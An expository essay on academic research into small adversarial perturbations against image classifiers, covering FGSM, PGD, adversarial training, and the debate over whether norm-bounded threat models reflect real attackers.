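# Why academic research on small adversarial perturbations continued after its relevance was questioned

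## Adversarial examples and the limit on perturbation size

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. It may be a spam email with a few innocent words added, or a photograph whose pixels someone has altered too slightly for a viewer to notice. Since 2013, much of the academic work has focused on altered images and has defined the task as a precise mathematical problem. The attacker may change an ordinary image only up to a fixed limit, and the defender tries to build a model whose answers stay the same under every allowed change. Critics have argued since at least 2018 that real attackers face no such limit. Papers on the problem were still appearing in late 2026.

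### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and outputs a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". The computer represents the image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), so it consists of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to between 0 and 1. The classifier combines these with its own stored numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for each possible label, then outputs the most probable one. A neural network does this in many layers, and a large one has millions of weights or more.

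*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) uses road signs to explain how developers set those weights. They collect many images with their correct labels, choose the general form of the model, and then adjust the weights to make its error on those images as small as possible. The measure of error is called the loss, written L(x, y) for an image x with correct label y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.99 for an image of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.01. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

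The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number increases. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The same calculation can be done for the pixels while the weights stay fixed. It then shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error, so an attacker who can compute it does not need to understand how the network recognises a stop sign.

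### The finding of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues came across adversarial examples while trying to interpret what deep networks had learned, according to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the label a network gave it. They expected the search to make visible changes to the background or the object itself, but the changes it produced were almost invisible.

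For an image x and a chosen wrong label, the researchers searched for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length that made the network give x + r that label, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. The exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting to find the smallest change that still produced that label. The method succeeded on every image they tried, for networks trained on handwritten digits, object photographs and stills from YouTube. In one set of photographs, the network AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

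When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly, whereas far smaller designed changes reduced accuracy to zero. The networks tolerated most changes, which suggests that they were not simply fragile. They failed along particular directions that an optimiser finds easily but random sampling almost never does.

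Some of the altered images also fooled networks they were not designed against. Digits designed against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with layers of 100 units, which made no errors on the unaltered images or on images with larger random noise. Between other pairs of models the rate was as low as 2%, but some examples fooled even networks trained on entirely separate data. An attacker without access to a model might therefore build a substitute, attack that, and send the result to the real target.

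Ian Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while co-writing the paper. Originally, the change had to be small. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, later preferred the broader definition given at the start of this section, which doesn't require the change to be small. Much of the literature published in between kept the narrower definition.

### Spam and malware came first

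By then, security researchers had studied inputs of this kind for about a decade. *Adversarial Classification* (Domingos, 2004) described spam, intrusion and fraud detection as domains where an adversary actively manipulates the data, so a classifier can quickly become less accurate once it is in use. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek) examined how spammers add words typical of legitimate email. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word, so the attacker's best plan is to change the words with the largest weights first and leave the rest of the message readable.

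Researchers in this area also used gradients, slightly earlier than those working on images. Šrndić and Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy fooled a nonlinear version of it in only 0.025% of cases. They attributed this to the nonlinearity. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013 and posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues designed an attack for nonlinear detectors that followed the gradient of the detector's score, and it fooled them easily. Fewer than ten added keywords were enough to fool a linear detector, according to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018).

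Biggio and colleagues also limited how far the attacker could move from the original file, but they argued that the distance should reflect the effort of the manipulation and be measured in a way that suits the application. A spammer, for example, can change only so many words before the message stops making sense. Someone disguising a malicious PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

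The image work developed largely apart from this tradition and, as Biggio and Roli document, rediscovered several of its results. It also began differently, by searching for the smallest change that flips a label, which is a sensible way to study how unstable a network is. For judging security, Biggio and Roli argue, it makes more sense to assume that an attacker uses all the perturbation allowed to cause a confident error, and then to plot how accuracy falls as the limit rises. They say the main misconception about such attacks is that adversarial examples must be minimally perturbed.

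### Norms, budgets and threat models

To limit the size of a change one needs a way to measure it. Write δ for the list of changes, one entry per pixel value. Researchers mostly use the lp norms, a family of measures with the general formula ‖δ‖p = (Σ |δi|^p)^(1/p). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

- The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Under an l∞ limit the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than the limit.
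- The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Szegedy and colleagues used this one.
- The l0 norm is the number of pixels changed, however large each change is. (Strictly it is not a norm, though the literature treats it as one.) The attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) works under a limit of this type.

The choice matters a good deal, as two changes to a 32 by 32 colour image show.

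| Change | l∞ | l2 | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.74 | 1,024 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1 |

The two perturbations are practically the same size by the l2 measure, but they differ nearly as much as possible by l0 and l∞. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance perfectly measures what people perceive as similar, and say they chose these three largely because most earlier work had used one of them.

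The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. For small colour images a standard value is 8/255 in l∞, which lets each brightness value move by 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. Any change that stays within such a limit is a norm-bounded perturbation. The attacker's problem then fits on one line:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

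In words: of all the changes within the budget, find the one that makes the model most wrong about the true label.

This line is part of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Here the attacker wants any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attacker would want a particular one, such as "yield" for a stop sign. The attacker can only add δ to an image that someone else has supplied. Researchers usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but Carlini and Wagner considered it realistic because someone who can only query a model can train a substitute and attack that instead.

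### A worked example

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation of why such small changes have such large effects, and it doesn't require a neural network. A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose some weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01, and a cat picture scores +0.5.

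The attacker has a budget of 8/255 per value and wants the score to go down. Where the weight is positive, the attacker lowers the input by 8/255; where it is negative, the attacker raises it by the same amount. (Values already at the edge of their range could not move the full distance, a detail the example ignores.) Each change lowers the score by 8/255 × 0.01, or about 0.0003, which is negligible. But there are 3,072 of them and they all push the same way:

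3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

The score falls from +0.5 to −0.46, and the classifier answers "dog". In fact five steps out of 255 would have sufficed.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each input moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.017. Szegedy and colleagues had observed the same pattern in their digits.

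In general, the shift equals ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so the total effect grows with the size of the image even though the largest change to any one pixel stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as others had speculated earlier. Designers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train.

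### From one gradient step to adversarial training

If a network behaves almost like a linear function near a given image, the attack on the linear classifier should work on the network as well. The gradient takes the place of the weights. The attacker computes it once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x).

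The fast gradient sign method, introduced in 2014, gave one type of neural network an error rate of 89.4% on handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit is large, though people could still read the digits.

The attack was also fast enough to use during training, which had been impractical with the slower search of 2013. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of ordinary digits and digits attacked using the network's current weights. The error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on attacked digits and also fell slightly on ordinary ones.

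A single step relies on the network being close to linear over the whole distance, which is only roughly true. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead took many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping any value that had moved beyond the limit. Biggio and colleagues had already combined gradient steps with a projection back inside a distance limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) added a random starting point within the limit and made this repeated-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), the centre of their work.

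Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The loss had many separate peaks within the budget, and these lay far apart but had very similar heights. This suggested that an attack that stopped at one peak would not miss a much higher one. They conjectured that no attacker relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that their evidence came from experiments on two image collections and was not a proof.

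The conjecture mattered for defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it during training, and they wrote it as a problem with two levels:

minimise over the weights the average of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The inner part is the attacker's problem described above, and the outer part is ordinary training on the images that the attacker produces. If the inner attack comes close to the worst case, a model with low loss on those images should resist other attacks within the same budget. Training against the one-step attack did not give this protection at larger budgets, because the networks adapted to its narrow range of examples and remained vulnerable to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned to give every image the same label.

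The new measure of success was robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, a network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, and the adversarially trained network classified 87.3% correctly. At a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The 2017 method made the network more resistant to attack but somewhat less accurate on unaltered images, and the network still misclassified more than half of the images under the twenty-step attack.

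The same figures show a weakness in the measure. The robust accuracy of the same network fell from 56.1% to 45.8% when the attack changed. A robust accuracy obtained by running attacks is therefore an upper bound, which a stronger attack may lower.

### Three views of what followed

By the end of 2017 researchers had a problem they could state in one line, a standard attack, a defence that partly worked and a score to improve, and Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers in two years. People disagree about whether this was a good use of effort. Critics say that most defence papers studied abstract games with no tie to any specific security concern, a case made at length in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Defenders reply that a simple, measurable problem can be worth solving even if it doesn't resemble real attacks.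 Goodfellow, a co-author of the critics' paper, recommended the norm limit as a tool for basic research only, and *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, presented robustness as more than a security question. A third view is that benchmarks, publication incentives and the length of a PhD kept researchers working on small perturbations after the doubts were well known.

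## The critics' case that small perturbations do not describe real attackers

Some of the people who made this case had helped to build the field. Five people wrote the 2018 paper, and four of them, including Goodfellow, worked at Google Brain, a research group at Google. Gilmer and colleagues criticised only papers that propose a defence against small perturbations and give security as the reason. They exempted research that uses small perturbations to study how networks generalise or how they compare with biological vision. Their argument against these defence papers has five steps.

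1. Anyone who claims that a defence improves security should describe a plausible attacker and name at least one real system that this attacker would want to fool.
2. Nearly all the defence papers, well over fifty of them, assume the same attacker, who receives a random image from the test data and may change it only within an lp budget.
3. Real attackers have more freedom than that, and no known system faces one who must keep the change invisible.
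4. Even for an attacker who had to keep the change invisible, an lp norm would measure visibility badly.
5. Many of the defences make more mistakes on ordinary images, which an attacker can exploit without changing anything.

They concluded that greater robustness to small perturbations has no clear relationship to security unless the defender knows what attackers can and cannot do.

The critics' case depends largely on their demand for a real system. This demand puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a defence, so the critics did not need to show that an attacker confined to small changes could never exist. They called their own scenarios sketches and admitted that they did not know every relevant fact about the systems involved. But they thought a security paper should offer at least a rough outline of this kind, and they knew of no work under the standard rules that had tried to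 secure a real system.

### Five levels of freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit. Attackers differ in whether they must start from an input that someone else supplies, and in what the result must still look like or do.

| Level | What the attacker may do | A real scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input in ways that nobody can detect | None found |
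| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content recognisable | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Build any input that looks real to a person | Passing a face-recognition camera in disguise while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Build any input that carries a certain payload | Sending spam, or malware that must still run |
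| Unconstrained input | Build any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

In the example of the pirated boxing match, the viewers are on the attacker's side. They have not paid for the match, and they will put up with cropping, a large border or a recording of a television screen. Pirates already use such tricks. If someone instead posts compromising pictures of another person to harass them, the viewers are neutral, but the pictures must still clearly show the victim. Neither attacker has much reason to hide the change from viewers.

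In the disguise scenario, the attacker gains nothing by staying close to an original face, although the alert guards make the scenario look closer to the standard rules. Suppose a camera checks every visitor against a list of banned people whose faces the guards do not know. Any of the banned people may try to get in, wearing any disguise that passes for a real and mostly uncovered face. The guards have no original to compare it with.

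Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would need indistinguishable perturbations, and did not find a compelling one. They granted that a less visible change often helps the attacker, because it is easier to deny and can be used for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one, or start from a different image. The standard rules make invisibility a requirement, when an attacker may only prefer it. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, added that invisibility only matters if somebody is looking. A company that verifies millions of faces by machine does so to avoid having a person check each one.

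Elections have since emerged as a plausible setting in which attackers would need imperceptible noise, because officials who notice tampering can investigate it. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and chose, by majority vote, the levels of noise they considered imperceptible. Under the l∞ norm, they chose 16/255. It is less clear whether an altered example would have to be indistinguishable from a clean original, which officials may not have, or would only have to look unsuspicious. Gilmer and colleagues had allowed for the discovery of such a setting. They advised studying the particular scenario with evidence from it, and would still have wanted researchers to work on other kinds of attacker.

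### Easier ways to do the same harm

Defence papers sometimes named a real-world danger, and Gilmer and colleagues examined the common ones. They asked whether the attacker would keep to small changes, and whether someone with that goal would bother to attack the machine learning system at all.

The most common example of an attack was a stop sign that an attacker alters so that a self-driving car misreads it. The attacker is free to use stickers or scratches, and the altered signs that researchers had made were far from subtle. It would be easier still to cover the sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down works against any classifier in any lighting. Wind also blows signs down, so designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway.

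Malware is a better example in one respect, because the attackers exist and have money at stake. Two defence papers had tried to protect malware detectors against attackers who change only a few of the features the detector extracts from a file. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that malware authors would pick a random malicious program and limit themselves to such changes. Malware authors can rewrite the code however they like as long as it still works, and sophisticated ones already encrypt the payload and randomise the routine that decrypts it.

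Papers on small perturbations cited a face recognition demonstration in which an attacker wears specially made glasses to pass as a particular person at a checkpoint. If a guard also compares faces, the attacker would do better with a high-quality prosthetic disguise, which fools both the guard and the machine. If the guard does not compare faces, the attacker only has to avoid looking suspicious.

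In the licence plate example, a driver alters a plate slightly so that traffic cameras misread it. However, people may review the photographs, and a motorist who receives the wrong fine can contest it in court, so the main effect of the misreading is that a person will look at the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, a retractable cover or fake mud would work against both cameras and human reviewers.

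The critics' arguments are about what a sensible attacker would do, and only a few observed attacks support them. They are stronger for signs and plates than for files. An attacker has to visit each sign to knock it down, while a program that alters files can run a million times with almost no extra effort, so the work of designing a clever attack is less of a deterrent online. But online attackers such as spammers and malware authors also have the most control over what they submit.

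### The test set attack

Under the standard rules, the attacker receives a random image from the test data, and nearly every classifier already gets some of those images wrong. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits the image unchanged and hopes the classifier gets it wrong. This works some of the time against every defence they surveyed, and more often when the defence has raised the error rate on unmodified images.

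On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 12.7%, compared with 4.8% for an ordinarily trained network. Someone submitting randomly chosen images would therefore need about 8 tries on average to find a mistake in the defended network, and about 21 in the ordinary one.

People do attack systems in roughly this way. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. Users with no apparent expertise had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a Modern Descartes blog post about their paper, describes the first threat to consider as "an army of internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things".

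Goodfellow disagreed with this part of the argument, and the paper includes a separate section on the alternative view. In that view, the number of errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find one, whether it works every time, and whether it also fools other models. The fast gradient sign method, for example, moves an image to one exact point. Together, these points take up no volume in the space of possible images, so random sampling would essentially never hit one. But an attacker can reach one in a single step, and most undefended models fail there. A model could therefore make more mistakes overall and still be harder to attack.

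How much ordinary accuracy to give up then depends on how often attackers are present. Let q be the share of inputs that come from attackers. A defence is worth having when

q × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − q) × (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs).

In the CIFAR-10 example, the defence lowers accuracy on unmodified images by 7.9 percentage points. The defended network kept 45.8% accuracy against twenty steps of PGD, so if the ordinary network gets nothing right under attack, the gain is 45.8 points. The defence therefore raises overall accuracy once q, the share of the time attackers are present, exceeds 7.9 / (7.9 + 45.8), or about 15%. Goodfellow pointed to a similar calculation for another defence, where the threshold was 7.1%.

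Both thresholds apply only if attackers stay within the budget. Against attackers who don't, the defended network may be no better than the ordinary one, and it still makes more mistakes on unaltered images. The dissent gives a good reason not to judge a defence by its ordinary error rate alone, but it still requires a realistic account of the attacker. Goodfellow made the same point when he asked researchers to approximate actual conditions of use.

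An earlier experiment by Gilmer and others supports both sides. On an artificial data set, an adversary could reliably find errors even in a model that misclassified fewer than one random input in 100 million, so a very low error rate did not protect the model. But the nearest errors were already about as far from the inputs, in l2 distance, as that error rate allowed. Moving them further away required lowering the error rate, which most defences for images had failed to do. Nobody had shown that error rate and distance are so tightly linked for real images.

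### A leading defence outside its budget

Gilmer and colleagues also tested an attacker who only has to preserve the content of an image. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within its l∞ budget of 0.3. The attacker could change pixels more than two steps from a digit's bright strokes by any amount, but had to leave the rest alone. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

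A cruder attack required no knowledge of the network's weights or how it worked. The attacker drew a line across the digit in a random direction, submitted the image, and tried another line until the network made an error. This took a median of six queries.

Mądry and colleagues had designed their network only for changes of up to 0.3, and Gilmer and colleagues called the background result unsurprising. The result suggests that further progress under the standard rules would not stop this attacker, though it doesn't show that the defence fails within its intended limit. It also suggests that raising the limit would not help. The altered digits are so far from the originals that a limit high enough to allow them would also allow pictures of other digits, and a classifier that gave the same answer for every image within that limit would be wrong about many of them.

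### Norms and what people see

Even if an attacker had to keep every change invisible, an lp limit would describe that attacker badly, because it compares two images pixel by pixel, which is not how people compare them.

If a 32 by 32 colour image consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black and white, moving the pattern one pixel to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 3,072 values change by the maximum amount. The l∞ distance is 1, the l0 distance is 1,024 pixels, and the l2 distance is √3,072, or about 55, compared with 1.74 when every value changes by 8/255, the full l∞ budget. These are the largest possible distances between two images of this size, yet a viewer would struggle to tell the two apart.

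Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting almost any picture by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person but is a large change in any lp norm. Striped pictures are the extreme case. A small limit on lp distance therefore rules out many changes that an attacker could make unnoticed.

A limit on the size of pixel changes also allows some changes that people notice. *Active Image Indexing* (2022), a paper on altering images so that a computer can recognise copies of them later, compares two altered versions of one photograph. In one, no pixel value changed by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, yet the changes were visible in flat areas such as sea and sky. In the other, values changed by as much as 23, but the changes were much harder to see because the researchers had placed them using a model of what the eye notices. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports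 an experiment in which people judged when a difference became just noticeable. None of the pixel norms matched their judgements, and neither did several more elaborate measures, including one that used a neural network's internal representations. The closest was the norm with p = 3, which is not one of the three in common use.

The problem becomes more serious at larger perturbation limits, because a change within the limit can alter what the picture shows. For *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) built an image editor that enforced an l∞ limit of 0.4, and one of them used it to turn MNIST digits into different digits by hand. For 88% of the results, at least 70% of the people who labelled them agreed on a new digit. The researchers then tested a model with certified robustness, meaning a proof that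 no perturbation within the limit changes the model's answer on a given input. The model had a guaranteed accuracy of 87% on the test set at this limit, but its answer matched the human label on only 12% of the hand-made images. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the model's answer would stay the same, even when the digit had changed.

MNIST budgets are unusually large, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that a sufficiently small lp perturbation is indistinguishable from the original. The usual 8/255 for colour images is much less open to this objection, though the margin is not enormous. According to Tramèr and colleagues, *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) showed that l∞ noise of 25/255 can reliably make people mislabel CIFAR-10 images, and by 2020 some researchers were trying to train models to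 withstand 32/255.

A better measure than the lp norms would be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification problem. Under such a distance, any picture of a cat would be closer to every other picture of a cat than to a picture of anything else. With one labelled example of each class, one could then classify any new picture correctly by finding the nearest example. Researchers use the lp norms as a substitute for this distance, which nobody knows how to write down. This partly excuses the choice, but it doesn't make the results any more informative about what people see.

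### A contest without a limit

Several critics tried to set up an alternative. In September 2018, two months after the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced a contest in which attackers could submit any picture they liked. Brown and Olsson, both at Google Brain, organised it with a group that included Goodfellow; Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many published defences; and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI.

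*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. A defender's model could answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, but it could abstain on no more than 20% of a set of ordinary images. Attackers had full access to the model and won by finding one picture that every human judge called a bird and the model confidently called a bicycle, or the reverse. The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

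The organisers also calculated how little the usual limit covers. If each pixel may move by up to 16 steps, it can take at most about 32 of its 256 values, or one eighth. Their example used images of 229 by 229 pixels, with one value each, so the allowed changes to all 40,152 test images together make up at most

40,152 × (1/8)^52,441

of all possible images. That is about one in 10^47,354. (The paper prints one in 10^4,494, a far larger fraction than its formula gives.) Either number is striking, but neither says much about risk, because nearly all possible images are noise that no judge would call a bird or a bicycle.

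The organisers held a warm-up with three fixed attacks before the main contest. Two kept their changes to the image within a norm limit, and the third rotated and shifted the image. The organisers knew that fixed attacks make a weak test, and demonstrated this with a "defence" a few lines long that added random noise to the input and rounded the model's outputs to 0 or 1. It completely stopped both norm-limited attacks without addressing the underlying weakness.

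The contest seems not to have gone beyond its warm-up. Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the leading entry listed on its code page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, in December 2019. Their entry had 100% accuracy against all three attacks on the 80% of images that counted. The organisers wrote that they were verifying it and preparing to launch the full contest. The page still describes the warm-up as under way, and Good First Issue's project listing, *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, dates the last change to the code to 17 September 2020.

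The organisers did not explain there why the contest stalled, but scoring it was laborious because at least three people had to look at every image an attacker submitted. Under a norm limit, a computer can do all the scoring because the correct label carries over from the original image.

### Carlini's call for real systems

Carlini returned to the question in two workshop talks. In the 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini judged attacks by whether they offered new ideas, targeted a real system and had a realistic threat model. Most of the examples lacked at least one of these. Carlini argued that researchers had become very good at generating adversarial examples and should now attack real content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. Someone attacking a content filter can make only a limited number of queries and doesn't know the network's design or how the site processes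 images before the network receives them. For malware, Carlini's slide reads "Lp perturbations don't matter". Carlini's reasons for urging this work were partly scientific, since real systems would expose the limits of the field's current tools.

Carlini's 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, was gloomier. It listed general-purpose robustness, robustness against worst-case attacks, and robustness against practical attacks as things researchers might want to improve. Carlini asked, "Who even is the adversary here?", and wrote "we still have a chance!" next to practical attacks. One example was a 2019 defence that monitors a series of queries and flags those that look like an attack. Carlini did not believe it worked, but still wanted more attacks and defences on practical systems. These are one expert's judgements, and neither talk measured how the field divided its effort.

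### How much of the research the argument defeats

Of the claims that fall under Carlini's three aims, the criticism applies most strongly to those about practical attacks. A defence paper that cites self-driving cars but tests only changes of 8/255 has not shown that the cars are any safer.

One reply to the critics is that complete security against an attacker who can make any content-preserving change requires robustness to small perturbations, because sufficiently small perturbations preserve an image's content. Gilmer and colleagues reasoned the same way about simpler attacks. If a defence fails against random lines, rotations and noise, it will also fail against a skilled attacker who can use them. The two sides therefore disagree about which kind of robustness to pursue first. The critics preferred to start with the simple transformations, because unskilled attackers can already use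 them and researchers can measure progress on them more reliably. I think the MNIST results favour the critics, since a network that had become very robust to small perturbations had gained no robustness to the background attack.

 The same results do not show that the step is useless, only that it protected against very little on its own.

Other parts of a system can also help defend it against attacks on the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues mention phones that check the depth and heat of a face as well as its picture, and voice assistants that could notify the owner whenever they receive a command. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) develops this idea, treating changes to the wider system and a manager's decision about whether the risk is acceptable as alternatives to a more robust model.

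The critics conceded a good deal about the value of this work as basic research. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that errors an adversary finds by optimisation are still errors and worth removing if possible, and they suggested presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. Goodfellow added in a footnote that work that helps explain fundamental techniques or shortcomings of deep networks may later have implications for security. Borji called the limit on perturbations "somewhat contrived" but also credited the research with invaluable insights. The critics' argument largely does not apply to theoretical work such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Such work starts from the puzzle that a network can give different answers to two pictures that look identical, which needs explaining whether or not anyone would exploit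 it.

Two of the findings are a problem beyond security. The best methods had improved the norm-based score more or less by optimising it directly, and Gilmer and colleagues noted that the gains seemed not to carry over to other threat models. This matters to anyone who hoped that solving the simple problem would help with harder ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that training for robustness made MNIST models more likely to miss real changes to a digit, even at perturbation budgets below 0.1. Both findings are reasons not to treat robust accuracy as a general measure of a model's quality, but they are no reason to stop studying why small perturbations fool models.

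Researchers still cite security and interpretability together as motives. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) defines adversarial perturbations as imperceptible changes and describes them as evidence of both a security flaw and a failure of interpretability, because the model's internal representations diverge from human perception. Only the security argument depends on there being an attacker, and it needs the kind of concrete example that Gilmer and colleagues asked for in 2018.

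## The defenders' case for a simple, measurable problem

Goodfellow co-wrote both the 2014 paper that set up the problem and the 2018 paper that criticised it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would generalise to other problems. Goodfellow did not mean it to describe a real attacker. In the workshop slides *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples* (2019), Goodfellow recalled expecting the game to be "mostly solved quickly", but it was still not solved after more than 2,000 papers. Goodfellow still considered it a useful task, but "definitely not the real task".

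Researchers who defend the problem claim that the limit on perturbation size makes progress measurable, that a model cannot be robust in general unless it resists small changes, that solutions carry over to other problems, and that the errors reveal how networks represent data. These claims are independent of one another, and the evidence for them varies a good deal. Position papers were still defending bounded problems of this kind in 2025 and 2026.

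### Scoring without human judges

Every image close enough to a photograph of a cat also shows a cat, so a computer can check a model's answers without the human judges needed in the contest that had no limit. Gilmer and colleagues accept that this lets researchers test a model on images that aren't in any dataset, but they add that it covers only a small fraction of possible images and that the rest are difficult to evaluate automatically.

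Stating a limit on the attacker also makes it possible to refute a defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide whose nine authors include Goodfellow and Mądry, calls the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" and says it does not perfectly match real threats, but defends it because it is well defined. If a developer claims that no change of up to 8/255 alters a model's answer on some image, a single counterexample refutes the claim. If the developer doesn't say what the attacker may do, critics either cannot refute the claim or can refute it trivially, for instance by replacing the whole picture.

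Carlini and colleagues also want to know how badly a model can fail, whether or not anyone attacks it. A system that fails once in a billion cases has about a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random trials, so random testing would almost certainly miss the problem. An optimiser searches for the failure directly. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) similarly treats performance under bounded attack as a simpler stand-in for the worst-case guarantees that high-stakes uses will need.

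The rules are simple, but robustness is hard to measure in practice because researchers know the right label for each altered image but not whether they have found the most damaging alteration. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences, note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so the computing time of every known exact method grows explosively in the worst case. Researchers therefore estimate robustness by attacking the network, and a weak attack makes a poor defence look good. Many published defences looked good for this reason until someone designed a better attack. The fixed rules did not prevent these mistakes, but they allowed other researchers to discover them.

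The scoring also depends on the assumption that small changes never alter the true label. Croce and colleagues took their limits on the size of a change from earlier papers, which had chosen them with that assumption in mind. The limits were 8/255 in l∞ or 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l∞ for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) checked the assumption on MNIST digits. For each digit, a program searched the training images for the nearest digit of a different class, trying small rotations and shifts of each candidate. It then altered the original to look more like that neighbour, without exceeding the limit.

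Forty people labelled the results. Under an l∞ limit of 0.3, 21 of 100 altered digits looked like a different digit to at least 70% of the labellers. Under the l0 norm, changing about 25 pixels had the same effect on 55 of 100. Carelessness does not explain this, because the labellers agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. Mądry and colleagues had trained their well-known MNIST network for the same l∞ limit of 0.3, so even at that standard limit, automatic scoring would judge some answers against the wrong label.

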